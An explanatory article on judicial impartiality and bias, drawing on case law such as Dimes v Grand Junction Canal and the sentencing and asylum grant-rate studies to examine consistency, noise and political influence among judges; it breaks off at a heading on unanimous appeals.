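# Can judges be impartial? Evidence on judicial bias, the argument from values, and what both mean for AI in courts

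## What it means for a judge to be impartial

Judicial impartiality is the duty of a judge to decide between the parties without favour, on grounds that apply equally to both. Scholars trace the idea to ancient Egypt and Babylon, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Conceptions of Judicial Impartiality in Theory and Practice* (2021). Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone is entitled to an "independent and impartial tribunal". Lawyers argue that impartiality treats the parties with equal respect and makes accurate fact-finding more likely, and that people who lose accept a ruling more readily when they trust the judge. They agree much less about what the duty requires.

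An English dispute over a canal shows the difficulty. In 1797 the Grand Junction Canal company bought farmland near Rickmansworth. The seller held the land by copyhold, an old form of tenure under the lord of the local manor. William Dimes bought the manor in 1831 and claimed the land after the seller died and no heir came forward. In 1838 a court found that the company had never acquired full legal title. According to the House of Lords law report, *William Dimes* (1852), he then put a bar across the canal and threw in a large quantity of bricks.

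The company sued, and the Vice-Chancellor, a judge, ruled in its favour. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld the order on appeal. He owned shares in the company worth several thousand pounds. Dimes had not known this, and Lord Cottenham said he had forgotten it (Bindman, 2019, *Life on the bench revisited*). In 1852 the House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed his decree.

Dimes could fairly demand that the ruling not depend on who he was. The same law should have produced the same order if Dimes had owned the canal and the company had owned the manor. He could also ask for a real chance to change the judge's mind. He could not demand to win, since the company was equally entitled to demand that, and finding a judge with no opinions about copyhold would not have helped him.

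### Three meanings of the word

In *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002), the US Supreme Court distinguished three meanings of judicial impartiality. Minnesota elects its judges, and a rule known as the announce clause barred candidates from announcing their views on disputed legal or political issues. Gregory Wersal, a candidate for the state's highest court, drew complaints in 1996 for attacking its decisions (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White*). He had asked, for instance, whether the court let confessed criminals go free because it distrusted the police. The state defended the clause as a safeguard of impartiality. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five, answered that the clause did not protect impartiality in any of these senses well enough to justify limiting free speech.

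The root meaning of impartiality is the lack of bias for or against either party. A judge who is impartial in this sense applies the law to one litigant as she would to any other. Scalia reasoned that the announce clause did little to secure this kind of impartiality because it restricted speech about issues, not people. Suppose a judge has said in public that no lord of a manor may reclaim land from a canal. Dimes would probably lose before her, but so would anyone else who made the same argument, regardless of who they were.

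"Impartiality" might also mean having no preconceptions about the law, which would give both sides an equal chance of persuading the judge on legal points. Scalia thought this neither possible nor desirable. Lawyers usually become judges in middle age, after a career spent forming views. He quoted William Rehnquist's 1972 remark that a new justice with no views on constitutional questions would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias". Minnesota's constitution requires judges to be "learned in the law". People also plan their affairs around what courts have already decided, so an argument that a higher court has accepted should start with an advantage over one that no court has accepted.

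The remaining meaning is open-mindedness. An open-minded judge may have preconceptions, but she considers opposing views and can still change her mind. This gives the litigant some chance of winning the legal point, though not an equal one. Scalia accepted that open-mindedness might be desirable in a judge, but he did not believe Minnesota had adopted the clause to secure it, because a candidate could state the forbidden opinion until the day before he declared and again once he was in office.

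The four dissenters also accepted that judges come to the bench with opinions. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that opinions a lawyer expressed before becoming a candidate do not disqualify anyone. The dissenters worried about commitment. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected to candidates who try to win votes by declaring how they would decide an issue before they have read the briefs or heard argument. Scalia replied that judges constantly commit themselves in earlier rulings, books and classes. That is true, but a judge who departs from her own lecture does not risk her job. On the narrow question of open-mindedness, the dissenters seem to have had the better argument.

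Scalia's distinction between parties and issues also becomes unclear when one kind of party always takes the same side of an issue. The state always prosecutes in criminal courts, so a judge who distrusts alibis as such treats all defendants alike but still favours the prosecution whenever a defendant offers one. In *Impartiality* (2005), the philosopher Bernard Gert gives a similar example from baseball. Two umpires can both be impartial between the teams even if, because they like different kinds of game, one favours pitchers and the other batters. Gert therefore defines impartiality relative to a group and a respect. A person is impartial in that respect if which members of the group gain or lose by his actions makes no difference to what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) also stresses that one cannot say whether someone is impartial without specifying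 between whom and in what respect.

Gert's definition needs adjusting before it suits a court. Many sound rules require whoever applies them to consider who gains, such as a rule that a firm should pay its more productive workers more. Hooker therefore proposes, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, that applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions the rule makes relevant. On this account, a judge is impartial if she gives a repeat offender a longer sentence than a first offender because the statute requires it, but not if she does so because she dislikes his accent.

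### Independence, consistency, correctness and neutrality

People often use "impartial" as general praise for courts, and so confuse impartiality with other virtues, the closest of which is independence. *The Valente Case* (Beaudoin, 2015) summarises a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished the two. Impartiality is a state of mind, while independence is a judge's standing in relation to the government, and depends on security of tenure, secure pay and the court's control over its own administration. Independence is a means to impartiality, and it matters most when the state is a party to the case.

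A judge can have independence without impartiality, or the reverse. In November 1998 the House of Lords ruled by three to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from arrest in Britain. One of the majority, Lord Hoffmann, chaired a charity belonging to Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, which had joined the case against Pinochet. The House of Lords (1999) set the ruling aside because of that link. Pinochet's complaint did not concern pressure from ministers, and he did not allege that Lord Hoffmann was actually biased. Conversely, a judge whom a minister could dismiss at any time may still decide every case impartially, though the parties would have little reason to rely on that.

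Gert argues that impartiality differs from consistency, which means treating like cases alike, although many philosophers have equated the two. He imagines a disgruntled umpire who widens and narrows the strike zone, the area through which a pitch must pass to count against the batter, every three innings. If the umpire does not care which team this helps, he is a bad umpire but an impartial one. The same would be true of a judge who sentenced harshly in spring and gently in autumn, whoever the defendant was. A judge can also be consistent without being impartial, for example by always finding for landlords. Hooker has criticised Gert for leaving consistency out of the concept of impartiality.

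The canal case illustrates the difference between impartiality and correctness. After the House of Lords reversed Lord Cottenham's decree, it heard Dimes's appeal against the Vice-Chancellor's original order and rejected it, according to the case summary *Dimes v The Proprietors Of The Grand Junction Canal and Others* (1852). Dimes had a good complaint about Lord Cottenham even though the company won anyway and Lord Cottenham had probably got the law right. Similarly, a fresh panel again rejected Pinochet's claim to immunity, with some modifications.

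Impartial judges also get things wrong. In the Pinochet case, Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that the House of Lords would reopen a decision if a party had suffered an unfair procedure, but not merely because it now thought the decision mistaken. Gert adds that if impartiality guaranteed a single answer, every split decision of the US Supreme Court would mean that at least one justice was partial, assuming that all of them knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that to be impartial is to be influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case. Taken strictly, this definition would wrongly treat any error about which considerations count as a failure of impartiality.

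Neutrality between moral views is harder to define, partly because some judges and scholars treat it as the same thing as impartiality. Statutes favour some moral views over others. If a landlord illegally turns away tenants because of their religion, the judge who rules against him may favour neither party, but she is enforcing one moral view over another. The legal scholar Stephen Parker, quoted by the Australian Law Reform Commission, says that most judges "are biased at one level" because they must uphold the values that their society has written into its laws. The value of impartiality therefore depends on the value of the law being applied. William Lucy observes that openness towards every legal claim would have had little or no value in the courts of the Third Reich, and Hooker thinks that applying a terrible rule impartially may be worse than applying it with favouritism.

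Judges disagree about whether a judge can rely on her own understanding of society and still be impartial. In *R v RDS*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1997, a Black teenager was charged with assaulting a police officer. When Judge Sparks, then the only Black woman on the bench in Nova Scotia, dismissed the charge, she remarked that police officers had been known to mislead courts, and that they overreact with non-white groups. The Supreme Court was divided. Two of its judges, with two more agreeing, held that her remarks gave no reasonable ground to fear bias. One of them later explained that neutrality would require a judge to rise above all values and perspectives, whereas impartiality requires her to try to open herself to all of them. The Australian judge David Ipp thought most judges would see no difference between the two ideas. He also called it novel, in Australia at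 least, for a judge to rely on her personal understanding of society without evidence from witnesses.

### The two rules of a fair hearing

The common law, which English judges built up case by case, protects litigants through two rules. *Nemo iudex in sua causa* means that nobody may be a judge in their own cause, and *audi alteram partem* means that both sides must have a hearing (Hodder Education Magazines, *Keeping judges impartial*). Groves (2009) explains in *The Rule Against Bias* that the first rule, against bias, concerns the decision-maker's state of mind, while the second, the hearing rule, concerns procedure.

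In *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* (1852), the House of Lords decided the case under the rule against bias without asking whether Lord Cottenham had actually favoured the company. Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose that Cottenham's shares had influenced him "in the remotest degree", but still thought it vital to hold the rule sacred. Such a blunt rule makes sense because nobody can inspect a judge's mind, and the loser would have to take on trust the result of any inquiry into whether the money mattered.

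Lord Browne-Wilkinson distinguished two uses of the maxim. A judge who is a party to the case, or has a financial stake in it, must step down automatically. If a judge has a looser tie, such as a friendship with a party, the courts ask how that tie would look to others. The law was fairly late to address judges' attitudes as well as their financial interests. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Liteky v. United States* (1994) that eighteenth-century English law did not require judges to withdraw from a case (recusal) because of bias. American statutes have required recusal of federal trial judges since 1792, but at first only if they had an interest in the suit or had acted as a party's lawyer.

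The hearing rule gives each side the chance to put its case and answer the other's before the judge decides. Without it, a judge's willingness to be persuaded would not help a party whose arguments she never heard. In 1972 the House of Lords changed one of its own orders about legal costs because the parties had not had a fair opportunity to argue the point.

### Trials, appeals and discretion

Most litigants meet a single judge. A trial judge rules on which evidence to admit, then either finds the facts herself or supervises a jury that does. She applies the law to those facts and, in most criminal cases, passes sentence. The loser can usually appeal to a panel of several judges, who mainly check whether the trial judge made a legal error and seldom hear the witnesses again. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), a research review by a law professor and a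 serving judge, reports that more than 80% of cases end in the trial court and that appeal panels are normally unanimous. Lower courts must follow the decisions of higher courts, known as precedents, when the same legal point comes up again.

Precedents and statutes do not determine every outcome. They often leave a judge discretion to choose among permissible results, as when a statute allows anything from two to five years in prison. In hard cases, competent lawyers disagree even after reading the same materials. Discretion can hide partiality. Hooker imagines a man, Ivan, who must reward people in proportion to their contribution to a joint project. Ivan ranks strength above planning, which is a defensible reading of "contribution", but he does so because he likes strong people more than clever ones. His allocation follows the rule, but he has not applied it impartially. Similarly, the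 fact that a sentence falls within the lawful range is little evidence that the judge was impartial.

Legal theorists have long disagreed about how much the law leaves to the judge. Legal formalism is the view that legal materials and sound reasoning settle most cases without the judge's own values. Legal realism is the view that those materials often leave the result open, so other factors, including the judge's personality, help decide it.

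The amount of room also matters for automated decision systems, which come in three main kinds. Coded rules are legal or administrative rules that programmers have written as explicit steps, so the same inputs always give the same result. A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or to miss court. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes in ordinary language.

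### Bias and noise

Judges define "bias" narrowly, as an inclination to favour one party or one of the lawyers, the legal ethicist Steven Lubet told NPR (2012). Their definition excludes a predisposition towards a certain view of the law. Researchers who study decisions use the word more widely, for any systematic deviation in one direction from what the law or another stated standard calls for. Such a deviation may come from an extra-legal factor, which is anything that affects a ruling although the law gives it no weight. Noise is unwanted variation in decisions on similar cases, with no common direction.

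Suppose the law calls for three years in prison for a certain kind of burglary. If all the judges of a court give four years to burglars from out of town, the court is biased. If they give two, three or four years to burglars whose cases differ only in the courtroom they were sent to, the court is noisy, even though the average sentence is right. Asylum cases come close to this second situation. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study in which some judges granted asylum in a high percentage of cases and others almost never did, so the outcome depended on which judge an applicant was assigned. Each judge could still have been impartial in the root sense of *White*, favouring no applicant over another.

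## How differences between judges are measured

A judge who grants asylum to 80% of applicants may be generous, or she may have received stronger cases than her colleagues did. To find out how much the judge matters, researchers have to compare judges on similar cases. They can study courts that assign cases at random, or give many judges the same file and ask each for a decision.

### Real cases dealt out by chance

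Suppose a computer randomly assigns 5,000 asylum applications to ten judges, 500 each. With that many applications, the judges will very likely get roughly the same mix of strong and weak ones, whereas a judge with only ten might well get mostly strong ones. A researcher then compares how often each judge grants asylum. If one grants 20% and another 70%, the applications cannot explain the gap, so it must come from the judges. The researcher can measure this gap without reading the files or deciding who deserved asylum.

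Judges can be compared this way only within one court. TRAC, a nonpartisan research project, publishes the record of each US immigration judge who has decided at least 100 asylum cases. According to TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), a judge in San Francisco refusing more people than a judge in New York is not enough to infer bias. Applicants usually file near where they live, and people from different countries settle in different cities. Lawyers are also easier to find in some places than in others.

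Even within a court, cases may not be assigned entirely at random. TRAC warns that some immigration judges now have specialised dockets, so their mix of cases differs from their colleagues'. Staff may also break the assignment rules. Del Villar Ortiz Mena developed statistical tools for detecting irregular assignments and applied them to the courts of Ecuador. When assignment is fully random, researchers can still compare only the judges' overall rates. A gap between two judges' rates shows that they would decide some cases differently, but researchers can't tell from it which cases those are or which judge is right.

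### One file, fifty judges

The federal judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, tried the other design on themselves in 1974, before Congress introduced sentencing guidelines. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, describe how fifty judges received presentence reports, in which a probation officer sets out the offence and the offender's history. The reports arrived five a week for six weeks, and each judge wrote down the sentence he or she would pass. The first twenty were real reports with the names, places and dates changed, chosen to resemble the courts' ordinary business. Four of them give an idea of the replies:

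| Type of offence | Most severe sentence | Median sentence | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion and related offences | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years in prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years in prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison, $5,000 fine | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years in prison | 3 years in prison | 4 years' probation |
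| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years in prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Even without the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case, they disagreed about prison in 12 cases, so a few unusual judges did not cause the disagreement. Partridge and Eldridge found no sign that experience on the bench made judges' sentences more alike. Sentences differed much less between districts than between judges in the same district.

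An obvious objection is that the sentences were hypothetical. Partridge and Eldridge conceded that the judges must have taken less care than usual, and that judges can more easily indulge a harsh or lenient streak when no family will suffer and no offender will go free. As a check, they looked at eight cases involving familiar crimes and at the 32 judges with more than five years' service. The spread of sentences was much the same. Unfamiliarity therefore probably didn't cause the disagreement, but the check provides little evidence about the effect of real stakes, since the experienced judges also knew it was an exercise.

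Other features of the design probably hid some disagreement. Two probation officers may describe similar offenders quite differently, but in the experiment every judge read the same description. But the experiment also left out the consultation with two colleagues that judges in one district normally held before passing sentence. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the results approximated what happened in court reasonably well, except in that district.

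The same-file design also shows which judges disagree and in which cases. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the fifty judges from most to least severe in each of 13 cases, then averaged each judge's ranks. Twenty-nine judges had averages within three places of the middle, but 26 of them had been among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in at least one other. One of them gave the lightest sentence in one case and the second heaviest in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient. Most of the judges would have looked alike in a study that compared only their average sentences.

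### Bias and noise in one formula

Statisticians combine bias and noise in a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average, over all the judges, of the squared gap between each judge's figure and the right one. It equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Bias is the gap between the judges' average and the right figure. Noise is the standard deviation of the judges' figures, which measures how far they scatter around their own average. The formula works because each judge's error is the bias, which all the judges share, plus that judge's distance from the average. When this sum is squared and averaged over the judges, the product of the two parts drops out because the distances above and below the average cancel.

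Suppose that the law, correctly applied, would give asylum to 40% of applicants in each of two courts. Court A's three judges grant 10%, 40% and 70%. Their average is 40%, so the bias is zero. Their rates differ from that average by 30, 0 and 30 points, and the squares of those differences are 900, 0 and 900, which average 600. This is the noise squared. Court B's three judges all grant 5%, to the same applicants, so the noise is zero. But the bias is 35 points, and its square is 1,225, so Court B has the larger total error even though its judges are perfectly consistent.

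Counting wrong decisions leads to the same conclusion. Suppose all the judges in both courts correctly identify which applications are strongest. Then Court A's strict judge wrongly refuses 30% of applicants, and its generous judge wrongly accepts 30%. Overall, Court A gets 20% of its cases wrong, compared with 35% for Court B.

Greater consistency can still reduce squared error even when it comes with some bias. If Court B's judges all granted 20%, their squared error would be 400, compared with 600 for Court A, although both courts would get 20% of cases wrong. Court B scores better because squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. Weighting errors this way is a choice, and it is not obviously the right one when each error is a wrong yes-or-no decision about one person.

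Nobody knows the right rate in real courts. Researchers can still measure noise, because they only need to compare judges' rates with one another, but to measure bias they must first determine what the law requires or adopt some other standard.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide noise further in the book *Noise*. Level noise comes from differences between judges' averages, as when one judge is generally stricter than another. Pattern noise comes from judges' different reactions to particular cases, as when one judge is hard on fraud and easy on drugs and another does the reverse. Occasion noise arises when the same judge would decide the same case differently on another day. If the three types of noise are independent, their squares add up to the square of the total noise.

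Grant rates show level noise. The rankings in the Second Circuit study suggest that pattern noise was the larger problem there, since removing the few consistently harsh or lenient judges would have reduced the disagreement only slightly. But each judge saw each file only once, so any occasion noise is mixed in with the pattern noise. To separate the two, researchers would have to give a judge the same file again after she had forgotten her first answer.

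### What grant rates can hide

Two judges who each grant half of their cases could agree on every case or on none, since each might grant the half that the other would refuse. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the legal scholar Joshua Fischman (2014) worked out how much we can learn from the rates alone. He defines inconsistency as the share of cases that two judges would decide differently if both heard them.

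If 100 applications could go to either of two judges, one of whom grants 20% and the other 70%, the judges would disagree about at least 50 of the applications and at most 90. Disagreement is lowest if the generous judge would grant all 20 of the strict judge's choices. They then agree on those 20 and on the 30 that both would refuse, and disagree about the other 50. Disagreement is highest if the strict judge's 20 are all among the 30 that the generous judge would refuse. They then disagree about those 20 and the 70 that the generous judge would grant, and agree only in refusing the remaining 10.

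If two judges grant shares *p* and *q* of the same cases, the share on which they disagree is at least the difference between *p* and *q*. It is at most *p* + *q*, or 2 − *p* − *q* if the two shares add up to more than 1, because some of the grants must then overlap.

Fischman compared these limits with the record of two US Supreme Court justices, whose disagreement can be measured directly because they hear the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal side 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Based on those two figures alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, fairly near the bottom of the range.

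Disagreement reaches the minimum only if the generous judge would grant everything the strict one grants. Fischman finds this implausible as a general rule, and *Judicial Errors*, a paper on Canadian refugee appeals, presents data that contradict it. The paper narrows the range of possible disagreement by using decisions that pass through more than one stage. It finds that judges disagree in at least 17% of appeals, two and a half times the estimate from earlier methods. That is a lot of disagreement, given that they allow only 14% of appeals on average.

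One reason may be that judges misread cases. In the usual model, every judge sees exactly how strong a case is, and judges differ only in how strong they require it to be. Norris adds the possibility that judges misperceive a case's strength, some by more than others. A judge who makes large errors can have an ordinary grant rate and still be hard to predict.

Researchers could learn more by giving judges the same case files, as was done in the Second Circuit, or by studying appeal panels, whose members vote on the same cases. Fischman notes a common criticism of using files, which is that the judges hear no advocates and do not have to write reasons. The weakness of studying panels is that their members talk to one another before they vote.

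Fischman also relates the gaps between judges to how much the law settles. In the earlier example, two judges with equal caseloads grant 20% and 70% of cases. If every case has one right answer, they must be wrong in at least 25% of cases on average. If neither is ever wrong, the law must allow either outcome in at least half of the cases. The grant rates alone don't show whether the gap comes from error or from unsettled law, but at least one of the two must be substantial.

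### Asylum decisions in the United States

The most striking figures come from asylum cases. An applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. Immigration judges decide many of these claims. They work for the Department of Justice, which can dismiss them, so they lack the job security of other federal judges.

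Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed about 140,000 decisions that 225 immigration judges made between 2000 and 2004. Court staff distributed cases to even out the workload, with few exceptions and without regard to the merits. To make the comparison stricter still, the three legal scholars looked at applicants of a single nationality within a single court:

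| Court and applicants | Lowest judge's grant rate | Court average | Highest judge's grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |

The Los Angeles judges with the highest and lowest grant rates each decided more than 100 cases (117 and 118), too many for chance differences in the cases they were assigned to explain a 72-point gap. By Fischman's reasoning, those two judges would have disagreed about at least 72% of Chinese applicants if their caseloads were comparable. Across applicants from fifteen countries with many successful claims, about a third of the judges in Los Angeles, Miami and New York had grant rates more than 50% above or below their court's average.

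Some variation is understandable, because a judge must decide both whether to believe the applicant's story and whether, if true, it meets the legal test. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected judges to disagree more over credibility than over law, but thought a sound system should keep even disagreement over credibility within narrow limits. Some offices came closer to this. In one region, asylum officers, who interview many applicants before any judge sees them, granted Ethiopian claims at fairly similar rates. Training and review by supervisors may have helped.

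Grant rates also varied with the judge's sex and earlier career. Female judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%. Their earlier careers may partly explain this difference. Among the women, 29% had worked for non-governmental organisations, defending immigrants or poor people, compared with 9% of the men. Judges with that background granted 55.4% of claims, and other judges 41.1%. Judges who had worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted 38.9%, compared with 48.2% for those who had not. The rate was 31.3% among judges with eleven or more years in those agencies.

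But careers did not explain the whole difference between women and men. Among judges who had never worked in immigration enforcement, women granted 59.4% of claims and men 39.6%. The difference also remained when Ramji-Nogales and colleagues controlled for the other factors they had measured.

These comparisons are weaker than the ones between judges of a single court. Judges receive cases at random, but their sex and careers are not randomly assigned, and the national averages combine courts with different applicants. Women who became immigration judges may have differed from the men in ways that nobody recorded. Another reason for caution is that male asylum officers granted asylum slightly more often than female officers, 44% to 41%.

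These figures don't show which judges are better. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues stress that a judge far from the average may be deciding correctly while the majority are too strict. They wanted unusual rates to prompt a closer look at a judge's work, but did not want judges disciplined for the rates alone.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

In 2006 the Attorney General announced a plan to improve the immigration courts, and TRAC's *Latest Data from Immigration Courts* later found smaller disparities between judges in ten of the fifteen busiest districts. The improvement did not last everywhere. TRAC suspects that pressure to clear a growing backlog left judges less time for training and discussing standards with each other.

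By 2025 the gap was as wide as ever in several large courts. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), one San Francisco judge granted 4.8% of claims over about six years and another granted 97.1%. The gaps between the highest and lowest judges had changed little in a year, and not in one direction:

| Court | Gap in points, six years to September 2024 | Gap in points, six years to August 2025 |
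|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| New York | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| Boston | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| Sacramento | 85.6 | 84.2 |
| Arlington | 86.1 | 84.1 |

The two periods overlap heavily, so a change would show up slowly in the table. The gap between two extremes is also a crude measure, because it tends to grow with the number of judges. TRAC also defines a grant broadly. It reports a 24.2% grant rate for one judge across 380 cases, but only five of those applicants received asylum. Another 87 received other kinds of relief.

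A gap between judges can also narrow in an unwelcome way, when the highest grant rates fall. In Miami, judges' grant rates ranged from 3% to 75% in the early 2000s for applicants from the fifteen countries in *Refugee Roulette*. From 2019 to 2024, they ranged from 2.5% to 31.5% for applicants of all nationalities. The comparison is rough because the mix of countries differs, but the range seems to have shrunk mainly at the top. Miami moved some way from Court A towards Court B, though whether its low rates are too low is a separate question.

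The same may now be happening across the country. Immigration judges granted 38.2% of asylum claims in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later. In June 2026 they granted 5.5%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). In fiscal 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned, equal to about 38% of the number in post at the end of fiscal 2024. Only 43% of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026 had served before President Trump returned to office.

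Replacing judges cannot fully explain the fall in the grant rate, which began under President Biden with a drop from over 50% to 32%. TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them refused a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. Government policy changed over those years, and the applicants may have changed too. TRAC warns that a judge's rate also depends on the kinds of cases on the docket, whether the applicants are in detention, and other things outside the judge's control.

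TRAC's figures for June 2026 are national and do not compare judges within one court, so they do not directly show whether the spread has narrowed. But the grant rate limits how often judges can disagree, because two judges can disagree about an application only if one of them would grant it. Disagreement is greatest when every application would win before the same share of judges. In that case, two judges picked at random would disagree in 2 × 0.382 × 0.618, or about 47%, of cases at a grant rate of 38.2%, and in about 10% at a rate of 5.5%. The gap between typical judges has therefore very probably narrowed, even if a few still grant often. This would be an improvement only if the right grant rate were close to 5%.

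### The price of consistency

Soon after *Refugee Roulette* appeared, the legal scholar Stephen Legomsky asked in *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice* whether adjudicators can achieve substantial consistency without sacrificing too much. He concluded that sometimes we must "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008). He feared that politicians would respond to the figures by tightening control over the judges, perhaps by firing those whom officials considered outliers. He thought this would severely damage the judges' independence, which was already weak.

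Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, defends assigning cases to judges by lottery. He accepts that this partly randomises outcomes, but argues that good judges are scarce and a lottery gives every litigant a fair chance of getting one. He adds that it roughly respects the politics of judicial appointments and lets researchers keep studying what influences judges.

Even if the lottery that assigns judges is fair beforehand, that does not make it right for a strict judge to send an applicant back to face torture. Legomsky's worry about dismissals is harder to answer. If the government fired the two more generous judges of Court A, the remaining judge would grant 10% of claims. Disagreement would disappear, but the court's squared error would rise from 600 to 900. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also rejected quotas for grants. They recommended better training and more independent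 review on appeal, which could bring judges' grant rates closer together without anyone in government choosing the rate.

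## How judges' politics affect their decisions

Researchers have studied politics more than almost any other explanation for why judges differ on similar cases. Judges often reject this explanation. At his Senate hearing in 2017, the future Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch said there was "no such thing as a Republican judge or a Democratic judge", as the American Economic Association reported. In the 1940s, the political scientist C. Herman Pritchett had begun testing whether politics influenced justices' votes by counting how often they dissented and who voted with whom. He found that they often voted in line with their political outlook, as Epstein and Waterbury explain in *Judicial Behavior* (2020).

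### The attitudinal model

Two later political scientists, Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, made ideology the main explanation for the Supreme Court's decisions. In their attitudinal model, justices weigh the facts of a case against their own political values and vote accordingly. "Rehnquist votes the way he does because he is extremely conservative," they wrote, in a passage that Harris and Sen quote in *Bias and Judging* (2019).

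Saying that Rehnquist voted as he did because he was conservative would explain nothing if his votes were the only evidence of his conservatism. Segal and Albert Cover therefore used newspaper editorials published during the justices' confirmations to score how liberal or conservative each justice was. For the justices from Earl Warren to Anthony Kennedy, the scores correlated at about 0.8 with how often each justice voted for the liberal side in civil liberties cases, so they account for about 64% (0.8 squared) of the variation among justices.

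This figure describes differences between justices' averages, not individual votes. Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, agreed in most cases even though their averages were far apart. Which of the two cast a vote accounts for only about 11% of the variation in their pooled votes. The rest comes from the cases and anything else that influenced the two justices.

Martin-Quinn scores estimate justices' ideology from their votes, so researchers can use them to track a justice who drifts left or right, but not to show that ideology explains votes. For lower courts, the Judicial Common Space scores use the politics of the president who appointed the judge, or of the judge's home-state senators if they belong to the president's party. Adam Bonica and Maya Sen score judges at every level using campaign donations. Many studies use only the appointing president's party.

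The Supreme Court is the model's strongest case because its justices have unusual freedom. They serve for life, no higher court can reverse them, and they choose most of their cases. In 2020 they decided about seventy, while the federal appeals courts decided about 50,000, according to Alma Cohen's *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (2024). The cases that reach the justices tend to be hard. A strong link between ideology and votes there shows how judges behave when the law leaves them a choice, but it is weak evidence about how judges decide routine appeals.

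### The strategic model

In 1964 Walter Murphy described more calculating justices, who want certain policies but consider how their colleagues, Congress and the president will react. Lee Epstein and Jack Knight developed this into the strategic model in 1998. Suppose a judge wants to strike down an entire pollution rule but expects Congress to respond with a law she would like even less than the rule. The attitudinal model predicts that she will strike it down anyway, but under the strategic model she may strike down only part of it. Researchers can compare the two models by checking whether judges vote differently when the people who can overrule or punish them change.

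Argentina is the clearest example. Its constitution, like the US constitution, lets judges stay in office during "good behavior", but new governments have routinely removed their predecessors' judges. Epstein and Waterbury describe Gretchen Helmke's finding that Argentine judges began ruling against a government once it started to lose power. The judges' own politics can't easily explain that timing.

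The evidence from the European Court of Justice is less clear. A side is more likely to win when more member states file arguments for it. This may be because the court fears that the states will jointly override it, or because governments tend to support the side with the better legal case.

In *Congressional Influence on Judicial Behavior*, Revesz (2001) tested whether changes in Congress and the presidency affected how D.C. Circuit judges voted on health and safety regulation between 1970 and 1996. The D.C. Circuit is the U.S. federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to government agencies. According to *Strategic Voting on the D.C. Circuit*, which covers the same research, the results fit the attitudinal model, in which judges vote sincerely according to their ideology. They also fit judges who are strategic but consider reversal by Congress too unlikely to worry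 about. Because the strategic model then predicts the same votes as the attitudinal model, it is hard to refute.

Judges may also want things other than policy. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, treat judges as workers who value leisure, promotion and good relations with colleagues. Promotion could reward political voting. *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (2026), a study of 2,588 judges, finds that those who ruled for the government more often were more likely to be promoted under Republican presidents, but finds no significant link under Democratic ones. This gives ambitious judges a reason to please a Republican president, but it does not show that they do so, because presidents may promote judges who already agree with them.

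### How colleagues change a judge's vote

Panels of three judges, chosen more or less at random, hear most federal appeals. In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (1997), Revesz found that ideology significantly influenced judges' votes in that court's environmental cases, but that the party of the other two judges on the panel mattered more than a judge's own.

Cass Sunstein and his co-authors found similar panel effects in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (2004), which covered about 5,000 published decisions on contested subjects. In areas such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation, Republican appointees tended to vote more conservatively, and Democratic appointees more liberally, when they sat with two appointees of their own party. Both tendencies weakened when they sat with two appointees of the other party.

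Cohen suggests that one judge might moderate two others by persuading them, or because they want to keep good relations or fear a critical dissent. The lone judge also has reasons to give way. Epstein, Landes and Posner discuss dissent aversion, the reluctance to write a dissent because it takes work and annoys colleagues.

### Unanimous appeals

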